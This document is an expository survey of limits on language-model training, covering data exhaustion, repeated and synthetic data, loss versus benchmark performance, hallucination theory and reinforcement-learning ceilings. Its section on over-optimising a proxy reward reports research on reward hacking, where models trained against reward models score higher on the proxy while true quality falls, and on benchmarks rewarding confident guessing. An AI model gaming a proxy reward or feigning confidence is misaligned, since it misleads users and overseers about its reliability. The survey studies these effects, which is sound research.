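*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This figure excludes low-quality text and allows for some repetition. In 2022 the same group had predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It moved the date after other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages can work better than books and scientific papers, and that developers can train on the same text several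 times with little loss.

Training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year, while Villalobos and colleagues estimated that web text grows by 0 to 10 per cent a year. They predicted with 80 per cent confidence that developers will use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. That prediction still looks reasonable. A run of 10^27 operations, like the largest of 2026, would need 50 to 140 trillion tokens, and at 2.4-fold growth the requirement would reach 300 trillion in one to two years. Languages other than English have much less text. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese accounts for only 1.3 per cent of web content.

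The Chinchilla formula gives a rough estimate of how close to the optimum the stock of public text could bring a model. For an infinitely large model trained on all 300 trillion tokens, the remaining gap would come only from the formula's data term, which is 0.011 nats per token on the newer fit and 0.031 on the older one. The estimated gap for a model trained with 10^27 FLOP is 0.04 to 0.07 nats per token, two to four times as large. A perfect judge would need 150 to 440 tokens to tell the infinitely large model's text from a human's. Raising that number to 10,000 would take at least 5,000 times the whole stock.

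Apart from the long extrapolation, these figures assume that models will go on learning from text as inefficiently as they did in 2022.

### Repeated data

The simplest way to stretch a corpus is to train on it for several epochs, or passes. In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to four epochs were nearly as good as the same amount of fresh text. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, explain the formula behind their scaling law. It replaces the number of training tokens with an effective number,

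U × (1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))),

where U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of epochs after the first, and R* is a fitted constant. If R* were 10, four epochs would be worth 3.6 epochs of fresh text and 40 epochs would be worth 10.8. No amount of repetition could be worth more than 11.

In practice, a network trained too many times on a small corpus overfits, which means it keeps improving on its training text but gets worse on new text. In this formula, however, repetition never does harm.

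### Different limits on the same 200 million tokens

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how low the loss could go with a fixed corpus and unlimited compute. They first trained models on 200 million tokens of web text in the usual way, choosing the best number of epochs for each size. Making the models larger helped little, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

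They then increased the weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step and makes memorising harder. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With this and other settings tuned for each size, the loss fell steadily as models grew, following

3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02,

where N is the number of parameters in billions. By this formula, a model with 1.4 billion parameters is already within 0.04 nats of the limit.

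Next they independently trained several models of 300 million parameters and averaged their outputs, forming an ensemble. Its excess loss fell roughly in proportion to the number of members, and an ensemble of three beat the loss predicted for an infinitely large single model. The ensemble did better when each member trained for more epochs and with less weight decay than was best for a single model, although this made each member overfit more.

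| Recipe, with 200 million unique tokens | Loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| Usual training, best size and number of epochs | 3.75 |
| One well-regularised model of infinite size | 3.43 |
| Infinite ensemble, members tuned as single models | 3.34 |
| Infinite ensemble, members tuned for the ensemble | 3.27 |
| Infinite ensemble of infinitely large models | 3.17 |

The last four figures are extrapolations, and the last is the least certain because it takes one limit after another. Kim and colleagues estimate that usual training would need 5.17 times as much text to reach a loss of 3.17. The best ensemble they actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, performed as well as usual training would with 3.75 times as much text.

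All these recipes use the same text, so the differences between their limits can't come from the data. Both improvements resemble parts of exact Bayesian inference. Weight decay acts like a prior that favours small parameters, and ensembling is a crude version of averaging over all the hypotheses that fit the evidence.

Kim and colleagues also trained a single model to a loss of 3.36, below the earlier 3.43. They had an ensemble of eight models generate text, then trained one new model of 300 million parameters on a mixture of this text and the original corpus. A plateau in a scaling curve may therefore reflect the training method more than the corpus or the architecture.

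The recipes seem to converge with more data. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and the fitted loss at unlimited data was between 1.89 and 1.96 for each of the three main recipes. We would expect this agreement if all three eventually learned the true distribution, but it depends on a long extrapolation from four corpus sizes. At 200 million tokens, the best recipe is still more than 1.2 nats above these fitted limits. A fivefold gain in data efficiency removes only about a third of the excess loss left by usual training. If the same gain held for the whole stock of public text, the Chinchilla data term at infinite model size would fall to between 0.006 and 0.019 nats.

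### Later recipes and conflicting advice

An infinite ensemble still has a limit because its members share their data. If our coin happens to land heads 75 times in 100 tosses, models trained on those tosses will tend to overestimate heads, and averaging them won't correct the mistake. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, analyse this in a simplified type of network. The expected squared error of an ensemble with E members is

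shared error + (individual error − shared error)/E.

The shared error is the average product of two ensemble members' errors on the same input. Adding members reduces only the rest of the ensemble's error, and in the paper's model, the lowest loss an ensemble can reach falls only as the corpus grows.

Several papers have since found ways to reach a lower loss on a fixed corpus. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on one billion unique tokens and reduced the loss from 3.12 to 2.98 by using smaller batches, which means less text between updates. Regrouping the documents in every epoch and changing how the network represents tokens lowered it to 2.95. The best number of epochs rose from 8 to 32. But small batches require many consecutive updates, and Min's extrapolation suggests that a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion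 unique tokens might need more than 20 years of training to get close to its best loss. Training time could therefore become the limit even with unlimited chips.

In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added a second training objective, in which the network predicts text with some of the preceding tokens hidden. They estimate that this helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text. Like Videau and colleagues, they found an interaction between model size and data that the Chinchilla formula leaves out. A shortage of text hurts large models more than small ones, so the estimates above for an infinitely large model may be too optimistic.

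The newer papers disagree about what a repeated token is worth. Lovelace and colleagues count it as fresh text but add a penalty for overfitting, which in the simplest version is proportional to

R × N/U.

Larger models incur a larger penalty, so under Lovelace and colleagues' law, the best choice beyond a certain budget is a larger model trained for fewer epochs. Muennighoff and colleagues had recommended the opposite, which Lovelace and colleagues attribute to the earlier team using constants fitted to another group's training runs. In a test with 500 million unique tokens, a model chosen using the new law had a loss almost 0.09 nats lower than one chosen using the old law at the same compute.

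*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) found a flaw in this advice too. On 100 million tokens, the recipe from Lovelace and colleagues reached its lowest loss, 3.35 nats, at 10^19 operations, and its predicted loss rose with further compute. When Baron and colleagues retuned the settings for each model size and used ensembles, the loss kept falling, to below 3.20 nats at 10^20 operations.

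Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, conclude that repeated tokens lose value faster when a model has more unique text per parameter. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, find the reverse. In their experiments, repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after four or five epochs when the model trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300.

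The two teams measured the value of repeated text differently. Qin and colleagues inferred it from a fitted formula in which repetition can never raise the loss. Chai and Xiong compared each repeated run with models trained on fresh text, and in about a quarter of the cases they could check, repetition left the model worse than a single epoch would have. The direct comparison seems more reliable because it doesn't depend on a formula. However, Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, and Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay cuts the overfitting penalty by about 70 per cent.

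Chai and Xiong also explain why earlier studies disagreed about large models. With a fixed corpus of one billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When the corpus grew in proportion to the model, the best number stayed near 4.

Fresh text isn't always better than repeated text, even when it is available. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that in a later stage of training, when models learn from long written-out reasoning, several epochs on a smaller set can beat one pass over a larger set at the same compute.

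### Synthetic data

Models can produce text much faster than people can. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI alone generated 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. But the output of a model trained only on a given corpus contains no information about the world that the corpus lacks. Simulating more tosses of a coin from an estimate of its bias doesn't improve the estimate. An exact Bayesian who already had the corpus would therefore gain nothing from the model's text.

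Real networks can gain from synthetic data because they extract less from a corpus than an exact Bayesian would. When Kim and colleagues trained a model on the original text plus text from another model of the same size, it matched the loss of 3.43 nats predicted for an infinitely large model. Such data can bring a network closer to the optimum given the corpus, but it can't move that optimum closer to the true distribution.

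Other results are less encouraging. Villalobos and colleagues describe experiments in which repeated training on model output made that output increasingly uniform and unrealistic, although mixing in human text reduced the problem. Qin and colleagues had a small model paraphrase each document up to 16 times. Paraphrases helped more than repeating the originals only for models with up to about 600 million parameters and little data. Their fitted law predicts that paraphrasing will stop helping at 7 billion parameters or with a large corpus. However, they tried only one paraphrasing model, and a stronger one might do better. A paraphraser trained on other text can also pass on some of that text's content.

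Finite text is less of an obstacle where a program can check the output. The rules of Go determine which positions are winning, and the rules of logic determine which proofs are valid, so a learner needs only enough computation to work out the consequences. AlphaZero learned from games against itself, and AlphaGeometry, a program for solving geometry problems, learned entirely from synthetic data. However, a network trained on verified proofs approaches the distribution of those proofs, so it may become excellent at mathematics without getting any closer to the optimal predictor of human text.

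Better selection of human text also changes the target. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined training methods and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 operations, using the newer data helped as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, and using the newer methods helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase. Villalobos and colleagues had expected only modest gains from data selection, though the newer datasets also drew on broader collections of web pages. Patel and Han compared their models on benchmark questions because loss is hard to compare between models trained on different datasets. This is good evidence that better data produce more useful models, but it doesn't show that those models' loss is closer to the entropy of any fixed body of text.

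### Images, video and experience

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web's images are equivalent to 300 trillion tokens of text and its videos to 1,350 trillion. Adding both to the 510 trillion tokens of unfiltered text on the indexed web would roughly quadruple the stock. At 2.4-fold annual growth, the larger stock would last less than two years longer, even if a token of video teaches a model as much as a token of text.

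It is uncertain whether finite text stops the approach to the optimum, partly because other kinds of data might help. Villalobos and colleagues cite evidence that training on an even mix of text and another kind of data can improve results on both, and leading models already learn from images. A video of a falling cup might help a network predict a description of one, but it is unlikely to help much with names, dates or an author's habits. Scientific databases are far larger, but in 2024 nobody had shown that data such as astronomical records helped train language models. Private messages and social media could supply about two quadrillion more tokens of text, but using them would seriously violate people's privacy and delay the shortage by about a year and a half.

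Learning from experience differs from all these because an agent can choose what to observe. If a situation comes up once in a million tokens, a text predictor has to read 100 million tokens to see it 100 times, while an agent that can create the situation needs only 100 trials. Experience could help most with rare cases, where a predictor's estimates are worst. It can also reveal facts that nobody has written down, and Villalobos and colleagues think AI will probably need it to surpass human knowledge of the real world.

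They give no estimate of how much text such learning could replace. Medical trials can't be run millions of times the way simulated games can, and the 1/(2n) rule applies to trials as much as to tokens. An agent trained on the results of its actions also has a different optimum, the best policy for its rewards, and its loss on human text doesn't measure how close it is to that policy.

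## Training loss, population loss and task performance

"Optimal" can refer to the loss on the training examples, the loss on fresh data from the same source, or success at a task. A network can be optimal by one of these measures and very poor by another, so we need to know which measure a theorem is about before applying it.

### Three targets

Suppose a source produces pairs of a context x and a continuation y, and a network f gives each continuation a probability f(y | x). On a training set of n pairs, the network's training loss is

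(1/n) Σ −log f(yᵢ | xᵢ).

Its population loss is the expected loss on a fresh pair from the source,

E[−log f(y | x)],

and the lowest possible value is the entropy of y given x. Task performance is E[u], where u scores what happens when people use the network, such as whether an answer is right or whether a robot picks up the cup. It depends on the choice of tasks and on the rule that turns the network's probabilities into outputs, as well as on the network.

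There are a million sums that add two whole numbers from 0 to 999. A network could memorise the answers to 1,000 of them in training and, on every other sum, spread its probability evenly over the 1,999 possible answers. Its training loss would be zero, the lowest possible. Its population loss would be about 7.6 nats per sum. The lowest possible population loss is the entropy of the answer given the two numbers, which is zero because they determine the answer. The network would get about one new sum in 2,000 right.

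*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) calls the common belief that training produces a model with the best possible population loss the "Objective Satisfaction Assumption". It divides the shortfall in population loss into three parts. Approximation error is the gap between the best possible function and the best network of the chosen architecture. Estimation error is the gap between that network and the one with the lowest training loss, and optimisation error is the gap between the lowest-training-loss network and the one that training finds. The paper states that none of the three can be negative, but optimisation error can be. For example, if the network with the lowest training loss had memorised its addition examples, a network that learned to add but fitted those examples less closely would have a higher training loss and a far lower population loss.

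Few optimality theorems concern training loss. One exception is the attempt to extend the power-seeking results to trained agents, which starts from behaviour that is optimal in training. Cao and Vempala's theorem and the bounds for Solomonoff's mixture concern population loss, because they are about predicting the source itself. The theorems of Conant and Ashby, Turner, Richens and Nayebi concern task performance, though the measure differs in each.

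### Training below the entropy

Badger and Neligeorge (2025), in *Know Your Limits*, tested whether it helps to stop a network from fitting its training text too closely. They trained a transformer with about 75 million parameters on only about 50 million tokens, for many epochs. At the best stopping point, its loss on held-out text was 3.515 nats per token. They then changed the objective to move each token's loss towards an estimate of that token's entropy, instead of pushing the loss as low as possible. The held-out loss fell to 3.364. Adding dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, lowered it to 3.280, compared with 3.440 for dropout alone. But the entropy estimates came from another model, which may have passed on some of what it had learned.

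They also claim to prove that once a network's training loss falls below the entropy, its loss on held-out text must rise by at least as much. The proof relies on no predictor having an expected loss below the entropy, which is true only if the predictor is chosen without looking at the data. A network could store the answers to its training examples and give the true probabilities everywhere else. If those examples never recurred, its training loss would be zero and its held-out loss would still equal the entropy.

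Training loss can fall below the entropy without any fitting. If a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time lands heads in 75 of 100 tosses, the true probabilities give an average loss of 0.568 nats per toss, although the coin's entropy is 0.611 nats. The experiment is good evidence that small corpora lead real networks to overfit, but the general claim is not a theorem.

### From one text to another

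A low population loss on one source does not guarantee a low loss on another. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied this relation using more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved during training. They compared each model's loss on general text with its loss on the correct answers to test questions, and found that the two usually follow

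test loss ≈ K × (text loss − E₁)^κ + E₂.

E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses that a model trained on the given corpus can reach on the text and the questions respectively, and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the training corpus moved the curve substantially, but changing the model's size, context length or optimiser settings hardly moved it. Replacing a transformer with Mamba, a quite different architecture, also had little effect.

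For example, two transformers of 417 million parameters were each trained on about 8 billion tokens, one from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and the other from C4, a broader web collection. Both had an average loss of 3.58 across several kinds of general text, but on the test questions the FineWeb-Edu model had an average loss of 4.04 and the C4 model 4.78. A Mamba model trained on C4 had a loss of 4.75 on the questions, almost the same as the C4 transformer.

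This suggests that current architectures learn similar things from the same data, so a theory of the limit may not need to depend on architectural details. But E₂ depends on the corpus. If the formula holds at unlimited scale, a model's loss on the questions approaches the lowest its corpus allows, which may be well above the lowest possible loss.

### Loss and benchmark scores

Developers usually measure task performance with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or problems. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39 per cent). On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, changed direction or got worse. Results also depended on the text used to measure loss. On one question-answering task,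 switching from web pages to computer code reversed which of two training corpora looked better.

Sudden jumps in task performance can come from the way a task is scored. Suppose a problem has ten steps and earns credit only if every step is right. As the chance of getting each step right rises from 70 to 90 to 99 per cent, the chance of solving the problem rises from 3 to 35 to 90 per cent. A steady improvement in prediction then looks like a sudden new ability. A better metric removes some of the irregularity, but not all.

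Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted accuracy Q directly to training compute C, using

−log Q = A/C^α.

For multiple-choice tests, Krajewski and colleagues first rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores zero. On twelve benchmarks, their formula predicted the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times the compute of the fitted runs, with an average error of about two percentage points. Predicting loss first and then converting it to accuracy gave relative errors about three times as large, even though loss and accuracy were closely related in their runs. The formula assumes that accuracy approaches 100% as compute grows without limit, but they also give a version with a lower ceiling for benchmarks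 with faulty questions.

Loss can be a good guide to task performance among models that share their training data and a poor one among models that don't, which helps reconcile these results. Krajewski and colleagues kept the data mixture fixed for each fit. When they trained on C4 alone, performance on code and mathematics was no better than chance. Qin and colleagues found that models trained on fresh, repeated or paraphrased text all fell on one curve relating loss to benchmark results. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, rely on a "perplexity-capability correspondence" (perplexity is the exponential of the loss), meaning that models with the same loss have the same abilities as long as their training data are the same.

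Loss corresponds less closely to task performance when developers train a model further for a particular use. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares versions of a billion-parameter model that differ only in weight decay. The version with the lowest loss, 2.609 nats, did noticeably worse after further training on reasoning tasks than versions with losses of 2.621 and 2.706. The larger difference in loss, about 0.1 nats, exceeds the estimated loss gap of a model trained with 10^27 operations. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that a pretraining schedule with slightly worse loss often leads to equal or better results after fine-tuning.

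Loss is still informative during supervised fine-tuning. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), runs with lower validation loss tended to earn higher quality ratings when the model, data and method were the same, with rank correlations ranging from a modest −0.38 to a strong −0.88. By contrast, *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) reports that for models trained on chemical notation, loss fell with scale but results varied greatly from task to task.

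### Why a good predictor may perform badly

Part of the explanation is that loss and accuracy measure different things. Suppose one network gives the right answer to every sum a probability of 40 per cent and spreads the rest thinly over the others. Its loss is 0.92 nats, but its likeliest answer is always right. A second network gives the right answer a probability of 99 per cent on nine sums out of ten, but on the tenth it gives a wrong answer 99 per cent and the right one 1 per cent. Its average loss is only 0.47 nats, but it gets one sum in ten wrong. In this example the conflict disappears at the exact optimum, because a loss of zero requires certainty about every right answer.

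In other cases it doesn't. Suppose 30 per cent of the people who reach a certain chess position find the winning move, and the other 70 per cent play a particular losing move. An optimal predictor of their games, with no other information about the players, assigns the winning move a probability of 30 per cent. If we sample its moves, it plays the losing move as often as the people do, and if we always choose its most likely move, it plays the losing move every time.

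Training a model to predict can still prepare it well for performing a task. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict human chess games, then used reinforcement learning to reward them for solving puzzles. Models with lower loss on the human games tended to solve puzzles better after a given amount of reinforcement learning.

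Actions also change what a system encounters next. A robot that learns by imitating demonstrations may make a small error and end up in a position the demonstrations never covered, where its predictions are worse and its next error is larger. The loss on held-out demonstrations doesn't measure performance in such positions. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) cites work in which choosing a robot's controller by validation loss gave substantially worse results than choosing it by trial runs.

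### Calibration and false statements

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30 per cent of the days when they forecast a 30 per cent chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration is desirable in a predictor, but Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, argue that a calibrated language model must make up facts when it generates text.

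Suppose a model is trained on many true statements of people's birthdays, and one fifth of the statements concern a person whose birthday appears only once. By a result that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of items that appear once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. About one fifth of future statements will therefore report a birthday that isn't in the training data, and a calibrated model generates such statements about one fifth of the time. But the training data doesn't show which date belongs to which of these people, so the date is wrong about 364 times in 365, and roughly 20 per cent of the model's birthday statements are false.

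Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the argument to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They compare generating text with the simpler task of judging whether a statement is valid. The rate of errors in generation is at least about twice the rate of errors in judging, when the judge sees equal numbers of true statements and random false ones. For facts with no pattern, they prove that with at least 99 per cent probability

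error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the share of training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the training data, m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, N is the number of examples and δ measures miscalibration. For questions about birthdays, with s = 20 per cent and perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8 per cent with a million examples and 19 per cent with a billion.

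δ is the rate at which the loss would change if the model scaled up the probability of every statement it considers fairly likely. If δ is not zero, scaling those probabilities slightly in one direction would lower the loss. A flexible enough network at a minimum of the loss should therefore have a δ near zero.

The theorem requires the correct answers to be random and independent of one another, so it does not apply to arithmetic or to facts that the text states many times. A model that matched the true distribution of error-free text would make no false statements, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, but it would need an impractical amount of data. The falsehoods therefore come from learning from a finite sample. More text may not remove them soon, because larger collections also mention more obscure facts. Real text also contains errors, which even a perfect predictor would reproduce.

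*Innovation* (2026) points out that the original argument also assumes a kind of regularity, roughly that no unseen statement is much likelier to be true than the others. Without this assumption, the bound guarantees nothing once the corpus is large compared with the number of statements missing from it. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the relation in simple models that predict each word from the few before it. As the share of facts seen only once rose from zero to 100 per cent, the rate of false statements rose roughly linearly from about zero to about 50 per cent. Giving extra weight to about 6 per cent of the training examples made the models less calibrated and in some cases halved their false statements, as the theory would suggest.

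Neither of the original papers concludes that false statements are inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that looks up answers in a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and otherwise replies "I don't know". It makes no errors, but it predicts text poorly. A model that declines to answer when it is unsure also withholds some correct answers, and how many depends on how well it can distinguish them from its wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives the example of a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25 per cent of the time. To reduce its errors to 5 per cent this way, it would have to withhold 52 per cent of its correct answers.

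Kalai and colleagues blame benchmarks for the false statements that survive later training. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a model with a 10 per cent chance of being right does better to guess. Under this scoring, the model that scores highest is not the best predictor or the most honest source. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model that it will lose t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, and the model should answer only if it is more than 90 per cent sure.

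### Over-optimising a proxy reward

Human raters can create the same incentive. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer fluent, confident answers to hesitant ones. Developers train a reward model to predict these preferences, then train a language model to score well on it. The reward model is a proxy for what people want, and optimising a proxy too hard can make the real result worse, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

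Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to judge every output would have cost too much, so they let one large reward model stand in for true human preferences. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements and optimised language models against these proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. When the system generated n answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the gain in true score followed

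d(α − βd),

and with reinforcement learning it followed d(α − β ln d). The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Larger reward models allowed more improvement before the fall.

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the first formula gives this curve:

| Answers to choose from | d | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
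| about 24 million | 4 | 0 |

Coste, Anwar and colleagues reported in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) that using several reward models, and scoring answers lower when the models disagreed about them, nearly eliminated the fall when choosing the best of n answers. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods that learn from human preferences without a separate reward model. The fall sometimes began before training had finished one pass over the data.

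Maier and colleagues argue that general-purpose AI needs a limit on how far developers optimise it, because every formal objective differs somewhat from what its developers want and nobody can tell in advance where the true value will peak. Their argument is weak on how far the true value falls after the peak. They cite mathematical results in which it can fall without bound, and consider this plausible as the default, but the outcome depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. Their claim about locating the peak is stronger, because Gao and colleagues could see the peak only by using a stand-in for the true score that they could consult as often as they liked.

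An agent past the peak is closer to optimal for the proxy but worse at what people wanted. If the proxy rewards success at a wide range of deep goals, the agent could meet the condition of Richens and colleagues' theorem, and so have learned an accurate model of its world, even as it became less useful.

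## Performance ceilings in reinforcement learning for reasoning

Nobody knows the lowest possible loss on human text, or the best achievable success rate at most practical tasks. Mathematics problems with definite answers are an exception. A perfect solver gets all of them right, so the optimal pass rate is 100 per cent, or slightly less if the answer key contains mistakes. Researchers can therefore see how far a trained model falls short.

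### Training on checkable answers

A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers. To train one, developers usually start from a base model, which has learned to predict text, and give it problems whose answers a program can check. The program compares the model's numerical answer with an answer key, or runs the model's code on tests. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

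In a common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model attempts each problem several times. Each attempt then receives an advantage,

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely.

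If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from it. When a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, all 16 fail 99.8 per cent of the time. The network may therefore be able to represent a policy with a perfect pass rate that training never finds.

### An S-shaped curve

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how pass rates rise with this kind of training. (A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip.) Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems. Every 100 steps, they measured its average pass rate over 16 attempts at each of 1,000 held-out problems. They described the results with

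R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R is the pass rate after compute C, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling the curve approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the gain from R₀ to A, and the exponent B determines how steeply the curve rises. The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

Reaching a fraction f of the possible gain takes (f/(1 − f))^(1/B) times the midpoint compute. With B = 1, a run needs 9 times the midpoint compute for 90 per cent of the gain and 99 times for 99 per cent. Khatri and colleagues combined the best methods they found into a recipe called ScaleRL, for which B was about 1.9. At that value, the same two levels take only about 3 and 11 times the midpoint compute. These runs get close to their ceilings quickly, but the ceilings are well below 100 per cent:

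| ScaleRL run | Ceiling A | Exponent B | Midpoint (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8 billion parameters | 61.0% | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| Longer answers, up to about 32,000 tokens | 64.5% | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 64.5% | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| Scout, a much larger model | 71.0% | 1.65 | 4,242 |

Three repetitions of the standard run suggested a margin of error of about 2 percentage points for the ceiling.

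Some changes that raise the ceiling slow progress at first. By these constants, after 10,000 GPU-hours the standard run has made 93 per cent of its possible gain, while the run with longer answers has made only 44 per cent. A developer who compared the two runs at that point might well choose the one with the lower ceiling.

### Which choices move the ceiling

The number format in the network's last layer had one of the largest effects on the ceiling. Some chips generate the model's answers and others update its parameters, and rounding makes the two groups calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise numbers in the last layer, the ceiling of an early version of their recipe rose from 52 to 61 per cent. Changing the formula that turns advantages into parameter updates also raised the ceiling substantially.

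Other choices mainly changed the speed of training. These choices include how the recipe averages the loss over answers, how it scales the advantages, and whether it penalises long answers.

The two groups partly overlap. The paper's abstract lists the handling of outdated answers, which an earlier version of the model generated, among the choices that mainly affect speed, but an appendix lists it among the few that move the ceiling. Skipping problems that the model already solves at least 90 per cent of the time also appears in both groups.

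The effect of each choice also depends on the rest of the recipe, so a choice that adds nine points to a weak recipe may not improve a strong one. Khatri and colleagues reversed one choice at a time in the finished recipe, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Every version had about the same ceiling, including the one with the less precise number format.

### The 100,000 GPU-hour forecast

For their longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and forecast the next 50,000. The measured pass rates followed the forecast closely. The same method worked for Scout, where they fitted the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extended the run to about 45,000.

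These forecasts are useful to developers, but they test the ceiling only weakly. According to the fitted constants, the longest run had made 93 per cent of its possible gain after 50,000 GPU-hours and 98 per cent after 100,000. Doubling the compute therefore added at most about 3 percentage points to the pass rate, so a prediction of no further improvement would have been wrong by no more than that.

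The estimated ceiling also depends on the formula. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the same run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, the estimated ceiling was 100 per cent. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered it to 74 per cent. The S-curve gave 64.5 per cent both times, which is a good reason to prefer it, and the run did level off near 65 per cent. Still, fitted ceilings share some of the ambiguity of fitted floors. The search for the best S-curve covered only ceilings between 45 and 80 per cent, so it could not have returned 100 per cent for any run.

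### A power law without a ceiling

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a study later published at the ACL 2026 conference, used a formula with no ceiling below 100 per cent. They trained models from the Qwen2.5 series, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. With L as the failure rate (1 minus the pass rate) and X as the compute or data spent, they fitted

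log L = c(N) − k(N) log X, where k(N) = K_max/(1 + N₀/N).

The slope k increases with the number of parameters, N, but levels off at K_max, and its growth was already slowing beyond 32 billion parameters. The formula fitted very well, and constants estimated from models of up to 32 billion parameters predicted how fast the 72-billion-parameter model would learn. The formula also fitted models from Meta's Llama 3 series.

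According to this formula, the failure rate approaches zero as training continues, but that doesn't make a perfect score practical. The largest Qwen model solved about 59 per cent of the held-out problems. If k were 0.2, a value chosen only for illustration, cutting its failure rate from 41 to 5 per cent would take about 37,000 times as much compute.

The two studies may be describing different parts of the same curve. At Tan and colleagues' batch size, one pass over their problems takes only about 100 updates, while the longest run by Khatri and colleagues lasted 7,400. A power law can fit the early part of a curve well even if the curve later plateaus.

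Tan and colleagues also found that, with the total amount of reinforcement learning fixed, using each problem up to 25 times made no significant difference, although using it 100 times led to overfitting. In next-token prediction, repeated text often becomes less useful after a few passes. Reinforcement learning may tolerate more repetition because the model writes new attempts each time.

### Whether a ceiling belongs to the task or the recipe

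One run levels off at 52 per cent and another at 71. The task cannot explain this difference, because the mathematics problems have the same correct answers whatever the training method. A fitted ceiling depends on the base model, training problems, answer length and recipe. A larger batch raised the ceiling of the same 8-billion-parameter model, so a fitted ceiling is not the bounded optimum for a network of a given size.

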